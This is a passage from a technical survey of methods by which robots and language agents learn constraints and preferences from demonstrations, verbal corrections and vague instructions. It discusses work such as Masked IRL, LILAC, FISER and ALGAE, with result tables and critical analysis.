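L\*LM gets its negative examples from the model's answers and from the options the expert did not choose. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, start instead with demonstrations already sorted into good and bad. They designed their method for language models, where a bad demonstration might be a reply that insults the user or reveals private information. The method learns a penalty function from the two sets, then trains an agent to earn reward while avoiding the penalty.

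Their proof of concept is much simpler than this. An agent crosses a grid of 25 rooms from one corner to the opposite one. Each room is described by a sentence such as "You are in room (2, 3)". One room is dangerous, and partway through training a second becomes dangerous too. Good demonstrations reach the goal without entering a dangerous room, and bad ones enter one. The learned constraint is a table, not a sentence as the paper's title suggests, and it gives the estimated probability that moving in each direction from each room breaks the rule.

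The method fills in this table crudely, labelling every step of a good run as safe and every step of a bad run as a violation, although a bad run may contain only one dangerous step. A harmless first move that occurs equally often in both sets gets a violation probability near one half. Chua and colleagues found somewhat raised probabilities for harmless moves, and probabilities that were too low for some dangerous ones. Inverse constraint learning avoids this problem by varying a short stretch of a safe run, so that it can identify the step responsible.

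The learned table is also not a strict constraint. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and a move certain to break the rule loses 0.5. If every route to the goal passed through a dangerous room, the agent would still score higher by going through it than by staying out.

Chua and colleagues compared the learned penalty with no penalty and with a penalty they wrote by hand from the true locations of the dangerous rooms. They ran each version ten times with a simple table-based agent and ten times with DistilBERT, a small language model. Success is the share of attempts in which the agent reached the goal safely, and violations are the average number of entries into dangerous rooms per attempt.

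| Agent and penalty | Success, one dangerous room | Violations | Success, two dangerous rooms | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, learned | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 1.52 |
| Table, none | 0.16 | 1.76 | 0.19 | 2.59 |
| Table, written by hand | 0.21 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 1.86 |
| DistilBERT, learned | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| DistilBERT, none | 0.30 | 1.34 | 0.29 | 2.18 |
| DistilBERT, written by hand | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

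The table-based agent broke the rule less often with the learned penalty than with none, but results varied widely between runs. Even when it had the correct locations of the dangerous rooms, it entered them more than once per attempt on average. It was therefore bad at finding a safe route, so its results are weak evidence of how well it had learned the constraint.

With the learned penalty, DistilBERT never entered a dangerous room, but it usually failed to reach the goal. Its success rate averaged 0.20 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.40, as would happen if it always succeeded in two runs and never in the other eight. With the handwritten penalty, it reached the goal 90 per cent of the time and almost never broke the rule. The learned penalty may have discouraged DistilBERT from moving through harmless rooms as well as dangerous ones, which would fit how the method labels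 bad runs.

The second dangerous room was only a limited test of adaptation. When it appeared, the researchers generated new demonstrations and labelled them good or bad according to the new layout. The learner had to update its table but did not have to infer from a sentence such as "the fire has spread to the next room" that an old rule now covered a new place.

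## Corrections given in words

Unlike a description, a correction gives the learner an example of unwanted behaviour along with a reason for rejecting it.

Suppose the robot carries the mug between the laptop and the colleague, 10 centimetres from each, and the person says "Not so close to the laptop." The rejection alone rules out the empty constraint, which a safe demonstration cannot do. But the rejection doesn't show whether the laptop or the colleague was the problem, because the route passed close to both. The words identify the laptop, although the colleague may be off limits too. "Stay away from the laptop", said in advance, would also have identified it, but the learner would not have known that 10 centimetres is too close.

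Corrections also reveal rules that nobody thought to state. Someone who would never think to say "don't break the plates" will object as soon as the robot's elbow moves toward one. But the robot has to break the rule, or come close to breaking it, before anyone mentions it.

### What one remark rules out

"Further from the laptop" may not mean that the robot broke a rule. At its weakest, it says that a changed trajectory would have been better than the one the robot executed. Suppose the learner scores a trajectory ξ as w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists its measurable features and w gives each feature a weight. If ξ′ is the changed trajectory, the remark says that

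w · (φ(ξ′) − φ(ξ)) > 0

The learner removes every set of weights that fails this condition. If the candidates are spread evenly around zero, that is half of them.

As an example, take two features: distance from the laptop, with weight a, and path length, with weight b. Both are measured in units of 10 centimetres. Each weight can be anything from −1 to 1, so the candidate pairs of weights fill a square with an area of 4.

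| Remark | Executed path | Changed path | Condition | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Further from the laptop" | 10 cm away, 80 cm long | 30 cm away, 90 cm long | 2a + b > 0 | 2 |
| "Not so far round" | 40 cm away, 110 cm long | 30 cm away, 90 cm long | a + 2b < 0 | 0.5 |

All the remaining weights reward distance from the laptop and penalise path length. Under these weights, 10 centimetres of extra distance is worth between 5 and 20 centimetres of extra path.

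The person never described the changed path, so the learner had to guess it. If, after the first remark, it had guessed a path 120 centimetres long, the first condition would have been a + 2b > 0. The second remark would then have contradicted that condition and left no candidates.

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, train a network to make this guess. The network represents trajectories and sentences as vectors in the same space, so adding the vector for "move farther from the stove" to the vector for the executed trajectory gives the vector for an improved one. A second network learns a reward under which the improved trajectory is probably better. This is a softer version of the cut described above.

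The method also uses the person's choice of words. She could have commented on speed or height but chose distance, so changing the distance probably matters most to her. In the desk example, suppose she could instead have asked for a path 10 centimetres shorter at the same distance from the laptop. If her first remark asked for the larger improvement, then 2a + b > −b, so 10 centimetres of distance is worth more than 10 centimetres of path. This removes half of the remaining area. In simulation, Yang and colleagues found that combining both kinds of inference worked better than using either alone.

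Ten people then taught a real robot arm to fetch a spoon hanging above a pan on a stove, both by giving remarks and by choosing the better of two trajectories. Remarks took 11 per cent less time per query, including typing, and received questionnaire scores 24 per cent higher on average. But eight people found choosing between trajectories convenient, while six found giving remarks convenient.

The researchers first trained the network on pairs of trajectories with sentences describing how the two differed. The robot then learned from corrections alone, without demonstrations of the right behaviour. It learned a reward, even though the researchers had told participants to keep the arm clear of the pan for safety, which sounds like a constraint.

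### How repeated cuts shrink the candidates

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies similar cuts to a constraint. People gave corrections by pressing keys or pushing the robot's arm rather than in words, and the method used only the direction of each correction, not its size. It used no demonstrations.

The robot knows the cost J of its task and how its actions move it. It repeatedly plans a short way ahead, takes the first action and plans again. The unknown constraint is g_θ(ξ) ≤ 0, where g_θ is a weighted sum of known features, apart from one fixed term, and θ is the list of r unknown weights. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest value of

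B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ ln(−g_θ(ξ))

The second term grows without limit as the plan approaches the edge of the permitted region, and γ sets how strongly it counts. Each correction gives two conditions on the true weights:

- Moving the plan in the direction of the correction lowers B, or at least does not raise it.
- The plan was still inside the permitted region when the person intervened.

Each condition is linear in θ, so it cuts away everything on one side of a flat boundary.

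Under the second condition, a correction is a warning about where the robot is heading, and its current plan counts as permitted. "Not so close", said after the robot has gone too near, is instead a rejection, and means the plan was not permitted. A learner that treats a warning as a rejection will forbid too much. The reverse mistake will lead it to permit something it should not.

The robot always uses the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. The next cut passes through that centre, so it removes at least 1/r of the volume whichever way the person pushes. That is half with two unknown weights, but only a tenth with ten. The number of corrections needed is at most

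K = ln(V_acceptable / V_start) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

where V_start is the volume of the starting region and V_acceptable is the volume of a ball of weights that would all satisfy the person.

In one simulation, a pendulum had to obey 0.6 × angle + 1 × angular speed ≤ 3, and the learner had to find the weights 0.6 and 1. At the start, each weight could be anywhere between −6 and 2, so the possible pairs covered an area of 64. Any pair within 0.02 of the true one was acceptable, which is an area of about 0.0013. Cutting 64 in half 16 times brings it below this. (The paper gives 17.28, apparently because its calculation leaves out the π in the area of a circle.) Simulated corrections took 11.8 cuts on average, while a comparison method that tried to match the size of each correction as well as its direction took 240. In another simulation with five weights, the formula gives a maximum of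 69 corrections, and the robot needed 25 to 30.

The guarantee assumes that the features can express the constraint and that the starting region contains the acceptable weights. It also assumes that the person intervenes before the robot breaks the rule and that her corrections point the right way on average. The method can sometimes detect a starting region that is too small. When the researchers limited both pendulum weights to between −1 and 0.8, which excludes the true value of 1, the estimates moved to the edge of the region and the method stopped after seven corrections.

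Wrong corrections are a bigger problem, because a cut is permanent. Fifteen people taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89 per cent of trials on each task, with about 16 corrections per success. With a real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving, they succeeded in 84 per cent of trials, with about seven corrections. Xie and colleagues attribute most failures to mistaken corrections. In one failed trial, the user wrongly told the drone to go up at the start and could not correct its path afterwards.

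The drone's learned boundary matched only the top edge of the gate. All its targets were higher than the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge and nobody had a reason to correct it near the bottom. Corrections, like demonstrations, cover only the places the robot goes during its task.

### Turning a remark into a forbidden area

A spoken "left" could replace a key press in such a system, but "avoid the rug" refers to a region rather than a direction. Santos and colleagues use a vision-language model to turn such a remark into a forbidden area on the robot's map. A new forbidden area changes only part of the map, so the robot saves time by updating its previous safety calculation instead of starting again. In one test the update took three seconds.

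The researchers compared robots with and without the remark, and with and without the safety controller. In a simulated home gym, the person wanted the robot to avoid the free weights area, and in a hallway, she wanted it to stay off a rug.

| Version | Home gym | Hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Broke the rule | Broke the rule |
| Safety controller only | Broke the rule | Broke the rule |
| Remark only | Collided | Broke the rule |
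| Remark and safety controller | Obeyed | Obeyed |

The safety controller could not protect an area that had not been specified as forbidden. With only the remark, the ordinary planner took the area into account but could not find a way round it. Following the rule made the robot's route less efficient, and the safety controller controlled the robot for 24 per cent of the gym run and 62 per cent of the hallway run.

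A real wheeled robot gave similar results when told to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape. Without the instruction, it cut through the area and reached its goal in 17.6 seconds. With the instruction and the safety controller, it went around the area and took 26.2 seconds. With the instruction but no safety controller, it hit an obstacle. The start and goal were fixed and only one outcome is reported for each version, so the tests show that the combination can work but not how reliable it is.

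In all these runs the person spoke at the start, so the remark was a description. Only one further test, in the simulated gym, introduced the remark partway through, after 6, 9 or 12 seconds. With the safety controller, the robot avoided the area if it had time to finish its calculation. When the remark came at 12 seconds, it did not have time, so it entered the area and then tried to leave as fast as possible. Without the controller, a remark at 9 seconds was already too late for the robot to turn away.

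The system uses language without demonstrations. Its update can only add forbidden areas, so telling it "You can cross the rug now" has no effect. If someone puts the exercise mat away, the floor where it lay remains forbidden.

### How far "Not there" reaches

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and a person says "Not there." She may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. If someone later moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot is allowed under the first rule but not the second.

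The remark could also apply only to this moment, perhaps because she was about to put a book there. It could cover this laptop, every laptop or all electronics. Later demonstrations can rule out some of these readings:

| Possible readings | Demonstration that would decide |
|---|---|
| The laptop or the table edge | With the laptop in the middle, she puts a drink near the edge, so the edge is allowed. Or she puts it beside the laptop, so the laptop is allowed. |
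| This laptop or every laptop | She puts a drink beside a different laptop, so the rule does not cover every laptop. |
| Every laptop or all electronics | She puts a drink beside a phone, so the rule does not cover all electronics. |
| This moment or from now on | She later puts a drink in the same place beside the same laptop, so the rule was temporary. |

The laptop rule and the edge rule each permit something the other forbids, so a safe demonstration can rule out either. In the other rows, the narrower rule permits everything the broader one does, so a safe demonstration can rule out only the broader rule. To rule out the narrower rule for certain, the learner needs another rejection or an answer to a question.

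### Corrections that last for a moment

Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) present LILAC in *No, to the Right*. LILAC treats every correction as temporary. The user steers a robot arm with a joystick, and her words determine what the joystick does. After "tilt down a little bit", pushing the joystick to one side might tilt the gripper. When she has fixed the problem, she presses a button to cancel the correction. LILAC uses only the latest remark, so it cannot interpret "undo that" or "no, the other way".

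LILAC combines demonstrations with later corrections. The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of complete tasks, along with short demonstrations of how the robot arm should respond to remarks such as "to the right". In a study with 12 people, LILAC completed significantly more tasks than a similar joystick system that did not accept corrections. Some participants relied on corrections so heavily that they moved the arm one direction at a time for most of the task. "Tilt" and "rotate" also caused confusion, because some participants gave directions from their own point of view and others from the robot's.

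This narrow scope suits "a little to the left", which would be harmful as a permanent rule, but it means the person would have to repeat "keep drinks away from my laptop" every day. Remembering earlier remarks helps even within one session. When Yang and colleagues changed a trajectory using only the latest remark, the robot could keep cycling between good trajectories without reaching the best one. Their reward learner avoids this in principle because it uses all the remarks together.

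### Corrections stored as rules

Several systems from 2026 use a language model to make corrections last. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), the robot starts from a written instruction, not a demonstration. The language model writes a program to control the robot and stores each later correction as a short rule or piece of code. It can read all the stored corrections when it writes a new program, so the person should not have to repeat them.

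The system in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) learns from verbal corrections and from the robot's own successful runs, and it also broadens the corrections it stores. For example, "You hit the table while you were moving" may become "ensure the robot stays a safe height above the table". The broader rule applies to more tasks, but the language model chose its scope. If the person was objecting to a sudden swing of the arm, the rule may also stop the robot from sliding a plate across the table.

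The language model may also fail to apply a stored sentence, or misapply it, when writing the next program, so the sentence is not strictly a constraint. Santos and colleagues' safety controller checks the robot's state against the forbidden areas while the robot moves, so enforcing the rule does not depend on the planner.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) combines verbal corrections with demonstrations more directly. In its system, FLEX, words determine which features matter and demonstrations determine how much each one counts. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model makes up to three changes:

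1. It adds a missing feature, such as distance from the laptop.
2. It broadens a feature that is too specific, for example from the laptop to all electronics.
3. It removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a bowl.

FLEX then uses demonstrations to set the weights of the remaining features.

The researchers compared FLEX with several methods, including one that could only add features. On a scale from 0 (worst possible behaviour) to 1 (best), the add-only method scored 1.00 in simulated navigation when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when a feature was too specific. They report that FLEX consistently outperformed the alternatives overall, which supports treating scope as a separate problem from finding the right object.

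Demonstrations can only partly correct a scope that is too broad. If FLEX has merged the laptop with all other electronics into one feature, they share one weight, so a demonstration in which the person carries coffee close to a phone also lowers the estimated importance of avoiding the laptop. To learn that only the laptop matters, FLEX would have to split the feature again. FLEX also learns a reward rather than a constraint.

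### Remembering cases and inferring rules

A learner can store the rejected case and reject only very similar ones, or it can infer a general rule. Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches using a simulated robot. The robot received only a yes or no after each completed action, without any words or demonstrations, except that in the first four jobs at each site it also learned which of all the available actions were acceptable. An acceptable action scored 1, an unacceptable one −1, and doing nothing 0.

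Their combined method checks its memory first. If it has already had a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it follows that verdict. Otherwise it combines predictions from memory, a set of about 1,800 possible rules and a simple statistical model, giving more weight to whichever has predicted earlier verdicts best. These are the average scores per job across 150 simulated sites:

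| Method | Every scene new | About 62% of scenes repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.492 | 0.653 |
| Rules and statistical model, no memory | 0.551 | 0.621 |
| Combined method | 0.573 | 0.699 |
| Knowing the true rule | 0.861 | 0.862 |

Rules helped more in new scenes and memory helped more in repeated ones, as their difference in scope would suggest. The robot did worse than it would have with perfect knowledge, partly because the test by design removed the true rule and others of its kind from the robot's list, and partly because of errors in recognising objects and their positions.

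A lasting correction can also go out of date. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) recommends storing what the robot observed, what the person changed and what happened next, so that the robot can check whether the correction still applies. It also points out that lessons expire at different times. Replacing a connector may change how hard the robot should push, but not the order in which it assembles the parts.

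When Zhang and colleagues changed the rule without telling the robot, the combined method kept using old verdicts when scenes repeated. It scored slightly above memory alone in one study and slightly below it in another. Deleting old approvals when a new rejection contradicted them raised the score only from 0.351 to 0.378, compared with 0.883 for a robot that was given the new rule.

A smaller test compared the combined method with an agent that used a language model along with stored examples and editable notes. In 30 jobs after a rule change, the language-model agent attempted four unacceptable actions, compared with nine for the combined method. The test covered only six series of jobs, three of them with a rule change, so the difference may not hold more widely.

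## Ambiguous instructions interpreted through a demonstration

A person guiding the mug across the desk may say only "Stay away." She hasn't named the object to avoid, but her path can indicate it, and her words can explain why she took that path. It helps to compare her path with the shortest one between the same two points. Suppose the laptop and the colleague are 70 centimetres apart, and the shortest path runs between them, close to the laptop, but she moves the mug towards the colleague.

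| Closest distance to | Shortest path | Her path |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10 cm | 35 cm |
| Colleague | 60 cm | 35 cm |
| Stack of papers | 50 cm | 50 cm |

If she said "Stay away", she probably meant the laptop, because it is the only thing she moved away from. If she said "Stay close", she probably meant the colleague. Her path can also clarify a remark that names an object without saying what to do about it. "Laptop" can be read as "stay away from the laptop", but "Papers" remains ambiguous because she moved neither closer to them nor further away.

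A rule to stay at least 30 centimetres from the colleague would also permit her path, but it would not explain why she left the shortest path, which was already 60 centimetres away. As in inverse constraint learning, the evidence is that she passed up an easier option.

### Completing the instruction

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm system that compares the demonstration with the shortest path. (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations.) The system gives the language model GPT-5 a description of the scene, the instruction and both paths. It prompts the model to identify how the paths differ in relation to the table, the laptop and a person standing nearby. The model then returns one or two complete commands that keep the user's wording.

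In the prompt, the researchers also advise the model to consider horizontal distance from the person and height above the table. In one of the prompt's examples, the arm carries the mug high above the table and directly over the laptop. The mug is now further from both, but under the prompt's advice only horizontal distance matters for a laptop, so the right answer is "Stay away from the table." This part of the meaning comes from the researchers' advice rather than from the demonstration.

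When a demonstration avoids two objects, the model returns a command for each, and the system trains on both. This is right if the person cares about both, but if she cares about only one and the model can't determine which, one of the commands is wrong.

### Marking what matters

A second language model, GPT-4o, converts the completed instruction into a relevance mask. This is a list of ones and zeros that marks which parts of the state matter. The state has 19 components:

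- the position of the gripper (3 numbers) and its orientation (9);
- the positions of the person (3) and the laptop (3);
- the height of the table (1).

For "Stay away from the laptop", the mask should mark the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. The system then trains a network to calculate a reward from the state and the instruction. A masking loss penalises the network whenever an irrelevant component affects the reward:

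L_mask(θ) = E [ Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m⁽ʲ⁾) · | r_θ(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r_θ(s | ℓ) | ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network.
- E is the average over all the training examples, each of which consists of a demonstration, an instruction ℓ and a mask m.
- Σ_s adds up the results for every state s in the demonstration, and Σ_j does so for the 19 components.
- m⁽ʲ⁾ is 1 if component j is relevant and 0 if it is not. The factor 1 − m⁽ʲ⁾ therefore removes the relevant components from the sum.
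- r_θ(s | ℓ) is the reward the network gives to state s under instruction ℓ.
- s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component j.

The full objective is

J(θ) = L_IRL(θ) + λ L_mask(θ)

L_IRL is small when the learned reward makes the demonstrations probable, under the same maximum-entropy model of the expert that Scobee and Sastry used. The number λ sets the weight of the masking loss.

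The desk example shows what the second term adds. Here are three rewards that could explain the person's path, with distances in metres. In the last column, the colleague moves 0.4 metres further from the mug.

| Reward | Shortest path | Her path | Change when the colleague moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Minus the distance from the colleague | −0.60 | −0.35 | 0.40 |
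| Average of the two | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

Her path scores exactly 0.25 higher than the shortest one under all three rewards, so comparing the two paths cannot distinguish the rewards. If the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", the mask marks the colleague's position as irrelevant. With λ = 10, the value used in simulation, moving the colleague adds 0 to the loss for the first reward, 4 for the second and 2 for the third. The instruction therefore rules out explanations that were consistent with the demonstration.

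Even with the mask, the network could learn to keep the mug on the left side of the desk and ignore the laptop, because the gripper's position is relevant. If the laptop was always on the right, this rule would fit the demonstrations just as well as the intended one. Demonstrations with the laptop in different places can distinguish the two.

### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues used a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug. They defined preferences with five features: distance from the table, the person, the laptop and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. Each feature could count positively, negatively or not at all. That gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one in which no feature counts.

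The researchers generated paths for 20 arrangements of the objects, with ten pairs of start and end points in each arrangement and five paths for each pair. They trained the network on 40 preferences, then briefly on 30 new ones. To test a learned reward, they used it to score pairs of unseen paths and counted how often the path with the higher true reward got the higher score.

The main baseline was language-conditioned reward learning, which gives the network the instruction but no mask. Masked IRL matched or beat it whether few or many features mattered. Masked IRL did well with five demonstrations per preference, while the baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many to perform similarly. The instructions in this test were clear, so Masked IRL needed fewer demonstrations because of the masks, not because it completed vague commands.

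For the test on a real arm, two experts guided it by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, two for each of 50 preferences in each of 12 arrangements. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* gives the total as 50, which appears to be the number of preferences. The difference matters because the method's main advantage is supposed to be that it needs little data.

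The researchers then tested the learned rewards on new preferences without further training. They used each reward to choose the best path from a fixed set and measured its regret, which is how much less true reward the chosen path earned than the best one available. Masked IRL's average regret was 44.8 per cent lower than the baseline's with masks from the language model, and 59.4 per cent lower with correct masks. Mistakes in the masks therefore raised its regret by about a third, from about 41 to 55 per cent of the baseline's.

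The project page for MIT CSAIL's *Masked IRL* shows a robot arm moving a cup under the instruction "Stay close to the table surface and away from the human's face." The baseline often failed to do both at once. Masked IRL kept the cup low, upright and at a safe distance from the face.

### Why deleting inputs failed

Hwang and colleagues also tested a simpler way to use a mask, which is to set every irrelevant component to zero before the network receives it. This method beat the baseline when the masks were correct but did poorly with masks from the language model, especially when there were many demonstrations.

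If the mask for "Stay away from the laptop" wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the position is deleted and the network cannot calculate the distance to the laptop, however many demonstrations it gets. It can still fit the demonstrations by other means, such as learning which side of the desk the mug usually travels on. More demonstrations may only make it better at this substitute, which fails when someone moves the laptop. That would explain why extra data did not help, although Hwang and colleagues say only that deletion probably removed information the network needed.

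With the masking loss, the network can recover from the same mistake. It still receives the laptop's position and can use it if doing so makes the demonstrations probable enough to outweigh the penalty. It also learns from many instructions together, so correct masks for other commands about the laptop can offset a wrong one. Soft weighting generally has this advantage when evidence may be wrong. The advantage depends on λ, because a large enough penalty would have nearly the same effect as deletion.

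The paper's sample mask shows how easily such an error could occur. It marks the table's height as relevant but the gripper's as irrelevant. Without the gripper's height, the network could not work out how far the mug was above the table. The sample may be there only to show the output format.

Two related methods use language as evidence about what matters. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) combines remarks with physical corrections by Bayesian updating. A remark changes the probability that a feature matters, and the correction supplies evidence about the same preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) asks people to choose the better of two trajectories and give a reason, such as "avoids collisions". Without the reason, the learned reward may depend on something that only happened to accompany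 the better trajectories. In tests where those coincidences changed, rewards learned with reasons were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from other methods.

### How well the demonstrations completed vague commands

Hwang and colleagues tested vague commands using six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. A program made the commands vague by removing either the object, leaving "Stay close", or the relation, leaving "Table". The researchers paired the commands for each preference with ten demonstrations.

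The language model recovered the right command 76.4 per cent of the time, averaged over five rounds. Random guessing would succeed about 42 per cent of the time if the two kinds of command were equally common, because there are three possible objects and two possible relations. The demonstrations therefore clearly helped. The score is slightly inflated, because the model returned 1.12 answers on average and a set of answers counted as correct if any of them was right.

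The researchers then compared masks made from the vague commands, the completed commands and commands that were clear from the start. Precision is the share of components marked relevant that were relevant. Recall is the share of relevant components that the mask marked. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Command | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
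| Completed from the demonstration | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Completing the vague commands closed a little over half of the F1 gap between them and the clear commands. All of the improvement came from precision. Recall fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, although the paper describes every measure as improving.

For a constraint, recall matters more than F1 suggests. Marking the person's position as relevant when only the laptop matters may make the robot too cautious or slow to learn, but failing to mark the laptop's position trains the robot to ignore the thing it must avoid. Given only "Stay away", the model may mark the laptop, the table and the person, which keeps the right object in the mask. If it wrongly completes the command as "Stay away from the table", the mask leaves out the laptop.

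Completing the commands improved the rewards learned by the baseline, deletion and Masked IRL when tested on new preferences. Masked IRL with completed commands had a 21.4 per cent higher average win rate than the baseline with vague ones. That figure combines the benefits of the masks and the completions. The researchers trained these networks on the most accurate of the five rounds of completions. Someone using the system would not know which round that was, so the average round is a better guide to the results they could expect.

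The networks trained on completed commands also received completed commands during testing. A person who says "Stay away" about something new would therefore have to show the robot what she means. Without a demonstration, the robot has nothing to compare with the shortest path.

### Choosing the path for comparison

Comparing a demonstration with the shortest path has the same weaknesses as inverse constraint learning. If the demonstrator moves in a curve out of habit, or to avoid an obstacle that the robot didn't detect, the model could wrongly infer "Stay away from the laptop." If the shortest path already keeps well clear of the laptop, the demonstration provides no evidence of this constraint.

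The method also uses each demonstration twice, first to complete the command and then to fit a reward under the completed command. If the person's habitual curve led the model to choose the laptop, a reward for avoiding the laptop will fit that curve well, so the good fit is not independent evidence that the completion was right.

Several demonstrations of the same rule could help. If each completion had a 76.4 per cent chance of being right and the errors were independent, the majority of five would be right about 91 per cent of the time. But the errors would not be independent if they all came from one habit. In that case, moving the laptop between demonstrations would be a better check. Hwang and colleagues do not report combining completions in this way.

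The idea of asking a language model to explain the difference between two paths comes from Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. Their system, ALGAE, compares the demonstration with the best path under the reward it has learned so far. It works in a cycle:

1. The robot plans its best path using the features it already has, such as distance to the goal.
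2. A language model names one missing feature that explains why the demonstration was better.
3. The model writes code to measure that feature.
4. The learner fits weights to all the features and plans a new path.

The cycle stops when the new path is close enough to the demonstration. Comparing the demonstration with each new path, rather than with a single shortest path, separates explanations that would otherwise be mixed together. Suppose a person keeps the mug both upright and away from the laptop. Once ALGAE has learned to avoid the laptop, its new path will differ from the demonstration mainly in how the mug tilts, which makes the second feature easier to notice. In a simulation with these two missing features, ALGAE's results improved with each cycle.

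Peng and colleagues also compared ALGAE with a language model that proposed features from the task description alone. After learning to keep a mug away from a laptop, the robot had to do it again with the laptop in a new place. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, ALGAE scored 0.93 and the model without demonstrations scored 0.54. When the robot had to keep away from a person instead, ALGAE scored only slightly higher, at 0.53 against 0.50.

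The only language ALGAE needs from the user is a description of the task. It relies on the language model to guess the reasons for her actions, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this works only when the model's assumptions match her wishes. If she steers around both a laptop and an old notebook but cares only about the notebook, the model will probably name the laptop. The word "notebook" from her would be enough to correct it. In the experiments, ALGAE also determined when to stop by using the true features, which a real robot would not have.

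People also pay more attention to some things than to others while demonstrating. Someone concentrating on the laptop may let the mug tilt without meaning that tilting is acceptable. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot directs the person's attention to features that her first demonstrations left unclear, then collects more demonstrations. It assumes the same reward throughout but allows for the possibility that she was more careful about those features the second time.

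### Inferring a request from earlier actions

A person's earlier actions can clarify an ambiguous instruction even when they don't demonstrate the task. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who puts several books in a box and then asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Her earlier actions suggest that "that" is another book. The paper's method, FISER, infers what the person wants before planning how to fetch it.

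Wan and colleagues tested FISER on HandMeThat, a set of simulated household tasks written in text. They trained a small network from scratch, with and without the separate step for inferring the request. They also prompted GPT-4 Turbo with advice about the tasks, again with and without that step. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| What the robot needs to resolve the request | People | Network: without, with | GPT-4 Turbo: without, with |
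|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 100 | 78, 89 | 82, 80 |
| Earlier actions | 80 | 55, 74 | 25, 36 |
| Earlier actions and choice of words | 40 | 36, 52 | 13, 18 |
| More than the robot has | 30 | 38, 43 | 9, 17 |

In the third row, the speaker's wording is a clue to what she wants. If there are books all over the room but only one coat, someone who wants the coat can ask for it without saying where it is. Adding "from the sofa" suggests that she wants a book, because the phrase specifies which one.

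Inferring the request first helped the network at every level and helped GPT-4 Turbo wherever the words alone were not enough. The network also beat people in the last two rows, probably because it had learned patterns specific to the simulator. GPT-4 Turbo made one of its errors by fetching a radish for someone making soup, which was a sensible guess, but radishes were not a soup ingredient in the simulator.

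A newer model also did poorly on the harder tasks. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, used FISER's prompting method with GPT-5 on 400 of the tasks. GPT-5 completed 81 per cent of those with clear requests, but only 18, 8 and 7 per cent at the three harder levels. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's, because the researchers used a different selection of tasks and chose worked examples at random. More recent models may do better.

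Hosseynzadeh and colleagues then replaced FISER's reasoning steps with a generated description and picture of each earlier action. Overall success with GPT-5 was 29.1 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent for FISER, and the difference was not statistically significant. The descriptions and pictures came from text the model already had, so unlike a demonstration or an answer from the person, they contained no new evidence about what she wanted.

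HandMeThat contains requests rather than prohibitions, but the same inference could identify what an ambiguous prohibition refers to. If someone has just moved two glasses away from her laptop and says "Not that one either" as the robot reaches towards the desk, she probably means the third glass.

### A completed command is still only a cost

Masked IRL learns a reward, so "Stay away from the laptop" becomes a penalty that benefits can outweigh. In the simulated preferences, every feature that mattered had the same weight. If the features are on the same scale, a robot told to stay close to the table and away from the laptop could move 10 centimetres closer to the laptop to get 10 centimetres closer to the table. The tests counted this exchange as correct. They measured how well the robot ranked and chose paths, not how often it came too close to something.

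The completed sentence could be useful without the learned reward. A robot could pass "Stay away from the laptop" to a safety controller like the one Santos and colleagues built, which treats an area as forbidden whatever the task. The controller would also need a distance, which Masked IRL does not extract from the demonstration as a separate number. Because almost one completion in four is wrong, strict enforcement would often protect the wrong object, so it would be safer for the robot to ask "Do you mean the laptop?" first.

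The tests of vague commands covered only the simplest cases, with one feature and one missing part, because removing parts from a longer instruction produced sentences nobody would say. A person is more likely to say "Careful with that, and not over there", which leaves out two objects and a relation.

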